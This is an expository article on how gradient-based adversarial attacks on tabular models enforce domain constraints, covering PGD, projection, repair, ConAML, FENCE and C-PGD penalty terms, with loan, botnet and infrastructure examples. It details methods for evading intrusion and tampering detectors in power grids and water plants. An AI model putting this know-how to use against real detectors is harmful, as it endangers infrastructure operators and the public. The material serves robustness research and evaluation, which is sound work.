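# Domain constraints in gradient-based adversarial attacks: penalty terms in the loss and projection

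## Adversarial examples under domain constraints and how they are measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known examples are images whose pixels have been altered too slightly for a person to notice. Banks, hospitals and network operators mostly run their models on tables instead, where each row describes one case and each column, or feature, holds one property of it. Similar attacks work on tables, but an altered row has to obey domain constraints, which are rules that every real input in the domain satisfies.

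If someone applies for a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month, those three numbers determine the monthly instalment, which is 332.14. If a model predicts that the borrower will default, an attack might flip the prediction by lowering the instalment to 315. The change is only about 5%, but the instalment no longer matches the other three values, so any software that recomputes it will reject the row.

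Network traffic has similar rules. Suppose an infected computer sends 10 packets totaling 12,000 bytes, and a detector flags the flow, the summary record of that exchange. An attack raises the byte count to 16,000 but leaves the packet count unchanged. The average packet would then hold 1,600 bytes, above the network's limit of 1,500.

Small changes rarely make an image invalid. In their systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out that a pixel is a continuous value in a fixed range, so a small shift in intensity leaves the picture looking the same. No equation relates one pixel to the next, so clipping values to the permitted range is enough to keep the image valid. Table columns, by contrast, mix amounts, counts and category codes on different scales. Attacks that ignore these differences can produce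 invalid values. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an image attack run without constraints put values as high as 247,739 into a categorical column named "State".

### Feature vectors and real objects

A model's input is a list of numbers computed from a real object, such as a borrower or a set of packets. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and write the computation as a feature mapping φ that turns an object z into a feature vector x = φ(z). Gradient attacks alter x. To do harm, an attacker needs an object z′ whose feature vector matches the altered one, and φ usually has no inverse that would produce it. Editing the object directly is also difficult, because an edit meant to change one feature tends to change others, which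 Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

An adversarial example is feasible if its feature vector satisfies every domain constraint used in the evaluation, and realisable if somebody can build the actual object. Feasibility is much easier to check, but it does not imply realisability. For example, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) forces altered flows back onto a set of feature constraints, but warns that a real attacker might still be unable to produce them on the underlying protocol.

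In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) give two reasons to attack feature vectors rather than real objects. Attacks on real objects need transformations written for one domain, which do not carry over to another, and manipulating and validating objects takes more computation than changing vectors. Putting explicit constraints on the vector is a compromise, and the results are only as good as the list of constraints.

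### Projected gradient descent and the constrained problem

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the usual test for image models. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

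x is the original input, y is its correct label and x^t is the altered input after t steps. L is the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from y, and θ is the model's parameters, which the attack does not change. The gradient ∇ shows how to change each feature to raise the loss fastest. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step size α. S is the set of allowed changes, normally a ball of radius ε around zero, and Π projects the result back to the inputs that differ from x by an allowed change.

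The radius ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance allowed between the original and altered input. Under the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any one feature, Π clips each feature to the interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. Under the L2 norm, which measures straight-line distance, Π scales down any change longer than ε to length ε.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points inside the ball for each of a handful of images, and the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, where no constraint such as an instalment equation rules out parts of the ball.

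PGD also assumes that the attacker can compute the model's gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls such attacks powerful for research but not very practical against real intrusion detectors, because outsiders lack access to the gradients. Their main use here is to test how well a model withstands a well-informed attacker.

With domain constraints the attacker's problem has three conditions. In the notation of Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, with H(x) for the class the model predicts and Ω for the set of constraints, the task is to find a change δ such that

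$$H(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \models \Omega .$$

The subscript p denotes the norm, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The original row comes from a real object, so it already satisfies Ω, and δ = 0 meets the second and third conditions. The difficulty is meeting the first without violating the third. PGD's Π enforces only the budget. When Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD in 2021 on a neural network that detects botnet traffic, it fooled the model on every flow, but none of the altered flows was feasible. On a credit-scoring network, it fooled the model on 22.2% of requests, and again none of the altered requests was feasible.

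A small ε is also weaker evidence of a minor change in tabular data than in images. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measures ε on a standardised logarithmic scale for network features. A full step of 0.05 on that scale multiplies the median feature by about 1.18 in raw units, and a step of 0.5 multiplies it by about 5. Distance also doesn't capture meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues observe that switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single column but may rightly change the lending decision.

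### Four types of constraint

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy sort the contents of Ω into four types.

Immutability constraints fix the features that the attacker cannot change. In LCLD, the credit dataset from the American lender Lending Club that both Simonetto papers use, 19 features are immutable because the lender controls them. For network flows, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* treats 42 features as mutable because the attacker's own machine determines them, such as the size and timing of outgoing packets. It keeps the victim's responses and the protocol fields fixed.

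Bounds set a feature's minimum and maximum values. LCLD has 47 input features and 94 bounds, which Simonetto and colleagues took from the extremes in the training data. This is convenient but slightly arbitrary, because a genuine request for slightly more than the largest loan in that data would count as infeasible.

A type constraint specifies whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category. Categories are often one-hot encoded, with one column for each possible value and a 1 in exactly one of them. A gradient step can leave 0.7 in one column and 0.3 in another, which doesn't correspond to any category.

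Relations tie features to one another, and here the split between linear and non-linear matters most. A linear constraint involves only sums of features multiplied by constants. Phishing data supply a plain example: the length of a web address's hostname cannot exceed the length of the whole address. The loan instalment is non-linear. With I for the instalment, L for the loan amount, R for the interest rate per month and T for the number of months,

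$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

The instalment is also a dependent feature, meaning that a constraint determines its value from the other features. If-then rules, such as the rule that an address containing "http" must contain a slash, are also non-linear constraints.

Linear constraints define a region with flat sides. Every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible, and standard methods can find the point in the region nearest to a given point. Non-linear constraints can make the region curved or split it into separate pieces. The two labels are not always applied consistently. The 2021 paper counts 326 linear and 34 non-linear relations in CTU-13, a dataset of botnet and ordinary traffic from a Czech university, while the 2024 paper describes all 360 as linear.

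### Three ways to enforce constraints

An attack can subtract a penalty term from the loss it maximises. The penalty is zero when a constraint holds and grows with the violation. Following the gradient then moves the example towards both misclassification and feasibility, and a weight on the penalty sets the balance between them, but the final example may still violate a constraint.

Projection replaces an infeasible row with the nearest row that satisfies the constraints, or with a nearby one that does. If the projection succeeds, the result is feasible, but the model may classify it correctly again.

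Repair overwrites chosen features with values computed from the others, for instance by recalculating the instalment from the loan amount, rate and term. It is quick and exact for equations of that form, but the result may not be the nearest feasible point and can fall outside the perturbation budget.

Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four databases in February and March 2025, followed citations from the results, and kept 53 studies that propose attacks on tabular models. Of these, 44 considered feasibility in some form. Structural constraints (the review's term for bounds and types) appeared in 38 studies, immutability in 33, and relations between features in 28 of the 53. Only 13 studies handled all three groups.

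Nineteen studies in the review enforced relations explicitly. The review counts 14 that used projection-based techniques, and cites two papers for logic solvers and three for penalty terms. It does not count repair methods separately and may include some under projection, because authors use the word "projection" loosely. All three penalty papers come from Simonetto and co-authors, several of whom also wrote the review. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which appeared after the review's search closed, adds another penalty method.

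Thirteen studies, some of them also in the explicit group, relied on implicit enforcement, mostly through generative models that learn to imitate the data. This is a weak safeguard, and the review cites work in which up to 99% of the rows generated by such models violated the constraints.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still lets its attack alter every retained feature in two network datasets, and leaves rules on immutability, type, range and relationships between features to future evaluations.

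### Measuring success

The usual attack success rate is the share of an attack's outputs that are misclassified, whether or not they are feasible. Simonetto and colleagues therefore report three shares of the attacked inputs: those for which the attack found a feasible example within the budget, those for which it found a misclassified one, and those for which it found one that is both, which is the feasible success rate.

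An attack can score high on the first two measures and still score low on the third. The invented counts below compare two attacks on the same 100 loan requests. Each attack produces one output per request, and every output is within the budget.

| Outcome | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feasible, classified correctly | 60 | 35 |
| Infeasible, misclassified | 40 | 15 |
| Feasible and misclassified | 0 | 25 |
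| Infeasible, classified correctly | 0 | 25 |
| Share feasible | 60% | 60% |
| Share misclassified | 40% | 40% |
| Feasible success rate | 0% | 25% |

Attack A fools the model only when it breaks a rule, perhaps by lowering the instalment alone. With one output per input, the share of feasible outputs and the share of misclassified outputs guarantee an overlap only when they add up to more than 100%. Simonetto and colleagues came close to that limit on the botnet data when they tried an older attack on a random forest, a model built from many decision trees. Of its outputs, 79.36% were feasible and 13.02% were misclassified, but 0% were both.

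When an attack returns many candidates for each input, separate scores for feasibility and misclassification can overstate its success, because one candidate may satisfy the constraints while a different one fools the model. MOEVA is a search attack that returns many candidates, which it tries and selects by the model's output scores instead of following gradients. Against a malware classifier, it scored 100% on both feasibility and misclassification, but its feasible success rate, which requires a single candidate to do both, was 39.3%.

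The 2024 paper instead reports robust accuracy, which is the model's accuracy after the attack. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy leave inputs that the model already misclassifies unchanged, and they treat an infeasible output as a failed attack by counting it as correctly classified. Suppose the 100 requests in the table are the ones a model classified correctly out of 125. Robust accuracy is then 100/125, or 80%, after attack A, and 75/125, or 60%, after attack B. A lower figure means a stronger attack, but a high figure may result from either a weak attack or a robust model.

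Results from the two papers are not directly comparable. Both measure distance by the L2 norm, but the 2021 experiments allow an ε of 0.2 on the loan data and 4 on the botnet data, while the 2024 experiments use 0.5 throughout. How infeasible outputs are counted can affect the results more than any of these settings. Plain PGD caused the model to misclassify every botnet flow in the 2021 test, so robust accuracy on those flows would be 0% if infeasible outputs counted as successful attacks, but 100% under the 2024 rule, which excludes them.

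## Linear constraints, projection and dependent features

Projection and repair can both make the output of a gradient attack satisfy linear constraints. For a single equation, each takes one line of arithmetic, but they produce different rows.

### Projection onto equations and inequalities

Write the equations as Az = b, with one row of the matrix A for each equation and one column for each feature. Let x now stand for the row after a gradient step. Its projection is the point z that minimises ½‖z − x‖² among all points with Az = b. To find it, attach an unknown multiplier to each equation, collect the multipliers in a vector λ, and set the derivative of ½‖z − x‖² + λᵀ(Az − b) with respect to z to zero. This gives z = x − Aᵀλ. Substituting that into Az = b gives AAᵀλ = Ax − b, and therefore

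$$z = x - A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}(Ax-b).$$

The vector Ax − b gives the amount by which x violates each equation, and the factor in front of it distributes the correction over the features. The inverse exists only if no equation follows from the others, so redundant equations must be removed first.

Suppose two pipes join into one, and a meter on each of the three pipes measures its flow, so that x₁ + x₂ = x₃. The original readings are (4, 6, 10). A gradient step raises the first reading by 1, giving (5, 6, 10), so x₁ + x₂ exceeds x₃ by 1. Written as Ax = b, the constraint has A = (1, 1, −1) and b = 0. Since AAᵀ = 3, the projection subtracts one third of (1, 1, −1) from the readings.

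| Method | Result | Change from the original | L2 length of the change |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Projection | (4.67, 5.67, 10.33) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.33) | 0.82 |
| Recomputing the third meter | (5, 6, 11) | (1, 0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Projection, third meter immutable | (4.5, 5.5, 10) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | 0.71 |

Repairing the example by recomputing the third meter preserves the whole step on the first meter, while projection keeps two thirds of it. However, the repair makes the total change much longer, and with an ε of 1 it would exceed the budget. If the attacker can't change the third meter, its column drops out of A and its value moves to the other side of the equation, leaving x₁ + x₂ = 10. Projection then keeps only half of the intended step.

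The answer also depends on how the features are scaled. If the model receives the third reading divided by 2, the constraint becomes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃′ = 0, and the same projection gives (4.83, 5.83, 10.67) in the original units. The third reading changes by more than it did without scaling because each unit of change in its scaled value counts double in the equation.

For an inequality aᵀz ≤ β, the feasible points fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A point that already satisfies the inequality stays where it is. Any other point moves straight to the boundary:

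$$z = x - \frac{\max(0,\; a^\top x-\beta)}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

Projecting onto several inequalities is harder, because the nearest point may lie on one boundary, on several or on none, and the right combination isn't known in advance. With m inequalities, there are 2^m possible combinations. The nearest point z to x is the solution of a quadratic program, which minimises ½‖z − x‖² subject to Gz ≤ h, where G and h collect the inequalities. Standard solvers can find it without trying every combination, and it is unique because the region is convex. However, a 1,000-step attack on the 389 botnet flows that Simonetto and colleagues attacked would have to solve 389,000 such programs, one per flow at each step.

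### Meeting the budget at the same time

The row must also stay within ε of the original. One approach is to project onto the constraints, then onto the ε-ball, and repeat until neither projection moves the row. These alternating projections converge to a point in both sets if the sets are convex and share a point. Here they share the original row, which satisfies the constraints and is the centre of the ball. However, the point they reach may not be the one nearest to the row before projection.

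If two meters are on the same pipe and no water enters between them, the downstream reading d can't exceed the upstream reading u. Suppose both originally read 21, and an L∞ budget of 1 allows each to range from 20 to 22. A gradient step produces (u, d) = (19, 22). Clipping to the budget gives (20, 22), and projecting that onto d ≤ u gives (21, 21). This point satisfies both conditions, so the procedure stops and returns the original row, even though the nearest point to (19, 22) that satisfies both is (20.5, 20.5).

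Dykstra's method finds the nearest point that satisfies both constraints. It also alternates between the two projections, but before repeating each one, it undoes the change that projection made in the previous round. In the example, clipping had raised u by 1, so the second round starts by lowering u by 1. This gives (20, 21), which is within the budget, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The projection onto d ≤ u had moved the row by (+1, −1). Undoing that gives (19, 22), which projects to (20.5, 20.5). Further rounds leave the row there.

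Linear equations combined with an L2 budget need no such iteration. Once the row satisfies the equations, so does every point on the line between it and the original, and shrinking the whole change to length ε gives the nearest point that satisfies both constraints exactly. Clipping under the L∞ norm can break the equations. With ε = 0.5, the projected change (0.67, −0.33, 0.33) from the three-meter example becomes (0.5, −0.33, 0.33), which violates the equation again. Multiplying the whole change by 0.75 instead would have preserved the equation.

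PGD's sign function causes the same problem. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0, 0). Removing the part that would break the equation leaves (0.67, −0.33, 0.33), and the attack can move any distance in this direction without breaking the equation. Taking signs changes the direction to (1, −1, 1). A step of size 1 from (4, 6, 10) then gives (5, 5, 11), where the first two meters add up to 10 but the third reads 11. Dividing the projected gradient by its largest entry instead preserves the proportions, so the step becomes (1, −0.5, 0.5) and the new readings, (5, 5.5, 10.5), satisfy the equation.

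### ConAML: calculating the dependent sensors

*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) scales its steps this way to attack models that detect tampering in power grids and water plants. Its introductory example is an electrical version of the three meters, in which one current must equal the sum of two others by Kirchhoff's law. A gateway removes readings that break such rules before they reach the model. The attacker controls some of the sensors and, in the most realistic setting, can't read the others or access the defender's model. The attacker knows the linear constraints, however, and has historical data to train a substitute model.

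Since the original readings satisfy the equations, the altered ones do too exactly when the change Δ satisfies ΦΔ = 0, where Φ is the matrix of constraints on the controlled sensors. Any sum of such changes also satisfies it, so the attack can add up small steps. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and set its entries for the other sensors to zero.
2. Solve ΦΔ = 0 by elimination. This splits the controlled sensors into independent ones, I, and dependent ones, D, with Δ_D = BΔ_I for some matrix B.
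3. Keep the gradient's entries for I and replace those for D with B times the entries for I.
4. Divide by the largest absolute entry and multiply by the chosen step size.

The attack stops when the model it is using misclassifies the readings or when it reaches its step limit. (The last line of the printed pseudocode returns the gradient from before the replacement, which would break the equations. The accompanying text describes the version above.)

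The third step discards the gradient's components for the dependent sensors, so the attack can move in a direction that lowers the loss. In the three-meter example, with the third meter dependent, suppose the gradient is (1, 0, −2). The loss rises if the first meter goes up, and rises twice as fast if the third goes down. The recipe produces the direction (1, 0, 1), along which the loss changes by 1 − 2 = −1 per unit. Projecting the gradient gives (0, −1, −1), along which the loss rises by 2. A projected gradient never points in a direction that lowers the loss. Elimination can also avoid this problem if the attacker applies the chain rule and adds each dependent sensor's share of the gradient to the sensors that determine it, but ConAML omits that.

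Li and colleagues reject PGD because neural networks are not convex functions, which is a weak reason. Projection needs a convex feasible set, rather than a convex network, to guarantee a unique nearest feasible point, and linear constraints always define a convex set. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on non-convex networks throughout.

For inequality constraints, ConAML first takes an unconstrained step. If the new point violates any constraints, the attack returns to the last valid point and treats those constraints as equations, so that it moves parallel to their boundaries. If that step violates more constraints, the attack adds them to the set it treats as equations. Once it reaches a valid point, it clears the set and tries an unconstrained step again. This method doesn't require a quadratic program, but it also doesn't look for the nearest feasible point.

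When the attacker can't see some of the readings, the attack draws plausible values for them from the historical data. It then searches for a single change that fools the model on a chosen share of the resulting rows.

The grid test uses a simulated network with 39 nodes and 46 lines, whose power flows are the features. Operators estimate the state of the grid from a linear model, readings = H × state, and reject readings that differ too much from those the model predicts for the estimated state. The matrix H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ projects any set of readings onto the nearest set that some state could produce exactly. A change to the readings escapes the check if this projection leaves the change unaltered, a condition that can be written as a set of linear equations. The test rows already contain false data, and the attack adds a further change to hide it from the model under attack. Li and colleagues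 set no limit ε on the size of this further change, since the attacker wants the false data to remain large.

The water test uses SWaT, a public dataset from a small, fully working treatment plant, with 25 sensor readings per row. The attacker controls two, five or seven flow meters. One rule is that a certain meter can't read more than the meter upstream of it. The other two require certain flows to agree within tolerances of 0.0403 and 0.153, which Li and colleagues set at twice the largest difference in the data.

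Before the attack, the defender's models were 98.3% accurate on the grid data and 97.2% on the water data. The table shows the percentage of false readings they detected after the attack, so a lower percentage means a stronger attack.

| What the attacker has | Grid: 10 / 13 / 15 sensors | Water: 2 / 5 / 7 sensors |
|---|---:|---:|
| All readings, defender's model | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 2 |
| All readings, substitute model | 21.1 / 48.9 / 30.0 | 0 / 53.2 / 89.3 |
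| Own sensors only, defender's model | 0 / 5.4 / 8.1 | 1.0 / 1.2 / 1.3 |
| Own sensors only, substitute model | 14.4 / 4.3 / 28.1 | 1.3 / 2.3 / 1.1 |

Attackers with a substitute model mostly did better when they could not see all the readings. With seven water meters, the defender caught 89.3% of the attacks that used every reading and only 1.1% of those that didn't. This is probably because a change that has to work on many sampled rows transfers to another model more easily than one that barely fools the substitute on a single row. Controlling more sensors did not reliably help attackers, because each additional sensor can add constraints.

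In the water plant, an attack without constraints evaded detection every time and injected false data about ten times as large as the weakest attacker managed under the constraints. The gap was smaller on the grid and disappeared with 15 sensors. The weakest attacker needed 132 to 210 milliseconds per grid example, which is fast enough because typical control systems sample their sensors every two to four seconds.

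Li and colleagues also tested an older attack that passes altered readings through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal data, to try to make the output obey the physical rules. On the grid, the detection model caught none of the attack's examples, but over 90% violated the constraints, and the operator's ordinary check would have removed them.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* reports much weaker results for ConAML in a harder test, where a single change has to work on every row of a class. On unseen rows, ConAML succeeded in 10.7% of cases on SWaT, 35.1% on traffic from medical devices, and 0% on the LCLD loan data. The paper's own penalty method reached 49.6%, 75.4% and 2.9%. The paper attributes ConAML's weaker results to oscillation, which arises when gradients from different rows point in conflicting directions. The loan data also include non-linear constraints,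 which ConAML's elimination was not designed to handle.

For SWaT, that paper takes its constraint from the data instead of the plant's plumbing. It looks for a vector c such that xᵀc is close to zero for every normal row x, that is, an approximate linear equation that the data already satisfy. On SWaT test rows, the average of xᵀc was 0.0098 for normal data and 0.1687 for anomalies. On LCLD the two averages were equal, at 0.0033, so the learned equation would not have helped an attacker identify which loan rows look abnormal. The experiments require only that xᵀc stay below its mean plus one standard deviation, which is considerably looser than requiring the equation to hold.

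### FENCE: updating families of features

ConAML's elimination relies on fixed linear equations, but averages and ratios don't fit that form. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019; journal version 2022) handles them by grouping features that must change together into families. Each family has a representative feature, and rules determine how the others change with it.

At each iteration, FENCE computes the gradient and picks the mutable feature with the largest entry. If this feature belongs to no family, the attack takes an ordinary step and projects the row onto the L2 ball. If it belongs to one, the attack moves the representative and updates the rest of the family according to the rules. If the row is now outside the budget, the attack halves the step and tries again. The attack stops when the model predicts the target class or the iterations run out.

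Most of FENCE's rules restore a constraint after the attack changes a feature. For an equation like xᵢ = xⱼ/xₖ, FENCE moves xⱼ along its gradient, leaves xₖ unchanged and recalculates xᵢ. If a ratio must stay between two limits, FENCE clips it to them. When the attack adds an event to a log, FENCE recalculates the average from the new total and count, and adjusts the minimum or maximum if the new event falls outside them. Other rules cover one-hot columns and weighted sums that must stay constant, including sums of ratios. Because some rules move only the representative feature by its own gradient, the recalculated features may push the prediction back, as they can in ConAML.

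Chernikova and Oprea describe two variants. "Projected" lowers the model's score for the malicious class within a fixed distance, while "Penalty" minimises the distance plus a weighted term for misclassification. Both enforce the domain constraints through the same family updates, so the names do not refer to how those constraints are handled.

Their botnet experiments use CTU-13. According to Stratosphere Laboratory's *The CTU-13 Dataset*, it consists of thirteen captures from 2011, each with a particular piece of malware running amid normal and background traffic. Stratosphere Laboratory's *Datasets Overview* (2015) describes background traffic as traffic whose origin nobody could verify. Sebastián García created the dataset and published it with a paper in 2014, and Stratosphere Laboratory notes that every flow was labelled by hand. FKIE-CAD's catalogue entry *CTU 13* lists seven botnet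 families on Windows XP machines and captures lasting between 1 and 67 hours.

Chernikova and Oprea used the three captures of the Neris botnet, training on two and testing on the third. They turned the connection logs into 756 features by grouping each minute of traffic by port, the number that identifies which service a connection is for. For each of 17 ports, the features give the total, minimum and maximum of bytes, packets and duration, and the number of connections of each type. An attacker can change the 432 features that describe outgoing traffic. Simonetto and colleagues later used the same features, which is why their version of CTU-13 has so many constraints.

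The attacker may only add traffic, since removing any could stop the malware from working. In one example, FENCE adds 12 connections on port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic. Each has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, which is below the 1,500-byte limit, and their total of 112,404 bytes matches the byte count in the new log entry. The model had detected 397 of the 407 malicious examples. FENCE fooled it on 99% at an L2 distance of 16. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks malicious traffic above benign traffic (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.98 to 0.93 at distance 8 and to 0.12 at distance 12.

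On individual connection records, where the attack could change only three features, it succeeded every time at distance 2. However, the model for these records was weaker even before the attack, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.70, compared with 0.97 for the model that used grouped features.

The other experiment concerns web domains that employees of a large company had contacted. The data have 89 features, 31 of them mutable, and include 412 malicious domains that the model classified correctly. At distance 20, the Projected variant succeeded on 98.3% of these domains and the Penalty variant on 79%. When Chernikova and Oprea picked the features at random but kept the gradient-based steps, the success rate was still 91.7%. Randomising the step sizes as well lowered it to 57%. On this dataset, choosing the feature with the largest gradient contributes less than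 its central role in the method would suggest.

A standard image attack by Carlini and Wagner also reached 98%, but its outputs were infeasible. In one of them, a single computer makes 233.56 connections while the average per computer is 59.94. Chernikova and Oprea tried repairing these outputs with the FENCE rules after the attack finished, but only 2 of the 412 still fooled the model, or about 0.5% (the paper prints 0.005%). The image attack had changed almost every feature, and the repair overwrote many of the changes needed for misclassification. FENCE changed four features on average. It makes repairs during the attack, so it computes its next gradient at a feasible row. Simonetto and colleagues saw a similar failure when they ran a solver on finished PGD outputs.

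A feasible domain record can still be hard to produce in practice. One FENCE example raises a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616, which an attacker can only achieve honestly by registering the domain and waiting. Chernikova and Oprea suggest making the feature immutable if changing it is too difficult.

They also describe their update rules as reusable across applications, but Simonetto and colleagues consider the released code too closely tied to botnet data to use elsewhere. The rules for ratios and averages are general, but somebody has to define the families, choose the representatives and decide the order of updates for every new dataset.

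### When the feasible set is not convex

The equation average = total/count alone makes the feasible set non-convex. Two connections totalling 400 bytes average 200, and four connections totalling 400 bytes average 100. The midpoint of those two rows has three connections, 400 bytes and an average of 150, but the true average would be about 133. Shrinking a change towards the original row can therefore make the row infeasible. FENCE avoids this by reapplying its rules each time it halves a step.

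The nearest feasible point may also not be unique. For example, if a port must carry either no traffic or at least 40 bytes, a gradient step that leaves it at 20 bytes is equally far from 0 and 40, so projection could return either. Each such rule can double the number of separate regions, and 30 independent rules would create about a billion. A quadratic program can find the nearest point within a single region defined by linear constraints. Solvers can often rule out most regions early, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

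Alternating projections also lose their guarantee. Suppose the port originally carries 40 bytes, the budget allows 10 to 70, and a step moves the value to 15. The nearest permitted value is 0, and the nearest value to 0 within the budget is 10. The nearest permitted value to 10 is 0 again, so the procedure alternates between 0 and 10 forever, even though the original 40 satisfies both conditions.

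Calculating dependent features still works for many non-linear equations because it doesn't require finding the nearest point. Li and colleagues describe the general method in an appendix but don't test it. The attack changes the independent features first, then computes the others from explicit formulas. CAPGD, a later attack by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, uses repairs of this kind. The loan instalment formula suits this approach because it gives the instalment directly and can be rearranged to give the loan amount. It has no general closed-form solution for the interest rate, so an attacker who makes the rate the dependent feature has to compute it numerically. If two equations determine the same feature, recomputing it for one can break the other, so the attack has to solve both together.

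## Constraint violations as penalty terms in C-PGD

A penalty requires only a number that measures how badly a row breaks a rule. Projection requires a way to find the nearest feasible row, and repair requires a formula that gives one feature in terms of the others. Constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD), which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021, derives the penalties automatically from a list of constraints. The user can attack a model in a new domain by writing new constraints, without changing the attack's code.

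### The constraint language

The user writes each constraint in a small formal language, whose grammar Simonetto and colleagues restated in 2024. A numeric expression, written ψ, can be a constant, a feature f, or the value x_i that a feature had in the original row. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two expressions gives another expression. A constraint, written ω, either compares two expressions (with <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >) or limits a feature to a list of values. The user can join constraints with "and" and "or".

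The term x_i lets a constraint restrict how the attack changes a feature. An immutable feature has the constraint f = x_i. If a botnet operator can add connections but not remove them, the constraint is f ≥ x_i.

Some rules need rewriting first because the grammar has no "if" and no powers. The phishing rule that an address containing "http" must contain a slash becomes "the count of http is zero, or the count of slashes is at least one". The loan formula contains (1+R)^T, where the term T is itself a feature. In the loan data, T can only be 36 or 60 months, according to the documentation of TabularBench, a later software library by the same researchers. The user can write the formula once for each term, with the fixed power written as repeated multiplication, and join the two versions with "or". TabularBench also lets users define their own mathematical operators.

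### From formulas to penalties

Every construct in the language has a matching penalty:

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ω₁ and ω₂ | penalty(ω₁) + penalty(ω₂) |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | the smaller of penalty(ω₁) and penalty(ω₂) |
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ), with τ a tiny positive constant |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | the absolute value of ψ₁ − ψ₂ |
| f is one of ψ₁, …, ψₖ | the distance from f to the closest ψᵢ |

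The sum of two penalties represents "and" because it is zero only when both penalties are zero. Their minimum represents "or" because it is zero when either penalty is zero.

Equivalent ways of writing a rule can produce very different penalties. Suppose an address has three occurrences of "http" and no slash. If the rule asks for at least one slash, the penalty is the smaller of 3 and 1, which is 1. If the rule asks for more than zero slashes, which means the same thing for whole numbers, the penalty is only τ, so the violation adds very little to the loss. In both versions, only the smaller penalty counts, so the gradient comes from the slash alone and the attack adds a slash rather than removing "http".

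The limit on packet size shows the same effect on a larger scale. A flow of 16,000 bytes in 10 packets averages 1,600 bytes per packet, which exceeds the limit of 1,500. The violation is 100 if the constraint is written as bytes / packets ≤ 1,500, but 1,000 if it is written as bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets.

### The loan instalment worked through

Take the loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, with its instalment of 332.14. A gradient step raises the loan to 10,500 and leaves the other values unchanged. The instalment formula now gives 348.75, so the penalty for the equation is |332.14 − 348.75|, or about 16.6. Its gradient is the rate at which it changes with each feature:

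| Feature | Change in the penalty | Move that lowers it |
|---|---:|---|
| Instalment | −1 per unit of money | raise |
| Loan amount | +0.033 per unit of money | lower |
| Monthly rate | +60.2 per percentage point | lower |
| Term | −8.1 per month | lengthen |

The split of the correction between the features depends on their scale. Suppose the rate and the term stay fixed. If the attack follows the gradient in unscaled currency units until the equation holds, the instalment rises by 16.59 and the loan falls by only 0.55. But models usually receive scaled inputs. If the loan amount is divided by 40,000 and the instalment by 2,000 (invented but plausible scales), the instalment rises by 11.52 and the loan falls by 153, which reverses almost a third of the original step.

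Repair would set the instalment to 348.75 and keep the loan at 10,500. This is simpler and exact, but repair only adjusts the instalment to fit the loan, never the loan to fit the instalment. Suppose the gradient step lowers the instalment to 315. Repair recomputes it from the unchanged loan, rate and term and restores 332.14, which undoes the step. The penalty also pushes the instalment back up, but it lowers the loan too, towards rows such as a loan of 9,484 with an instalment of 315. With a penalty, a gradient step on a dependent feature can therefore lead to changes in the features that determine it.

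This penalty is imprecise because the absolute value has the same slope however small the violation, so steps of fixed size overshoot. With the loan held at 10,500 and steps of 10, the instalment goes from 332.14 to 342.14, to 352.14, then back to 342.14, and never reaches 348.75. Smaller steps bring it closer, but a strict check will still reject a row that is off by a cent. TabularBench lets the user set a tolerance for equalities.

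### The penalised loss and its limits

C-PGD subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD maximises. With h for the network and l for its ordinary loss, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y,h,\Omega) = l(h(x),y) - \sum_{\omega_i \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x,\omega_i).$$

C-PGD gives every penalty the same weight, in whatever units its formula produces. The usual classification loss rises from 0.69 to 2.30 when the probability of the correct class falls from 50% to 10%. A penalty of 16.6 in raw money would therefore dominate the total loss, while the same violation divided by 2,000 would be 0.008 and have little effect. Later attacks add weights to correct for this.

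Simonetto and colleagues include only constraints with convex penalties in the sum. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Descent on a convex function can't get stuck in a low point that isn't the lowest.

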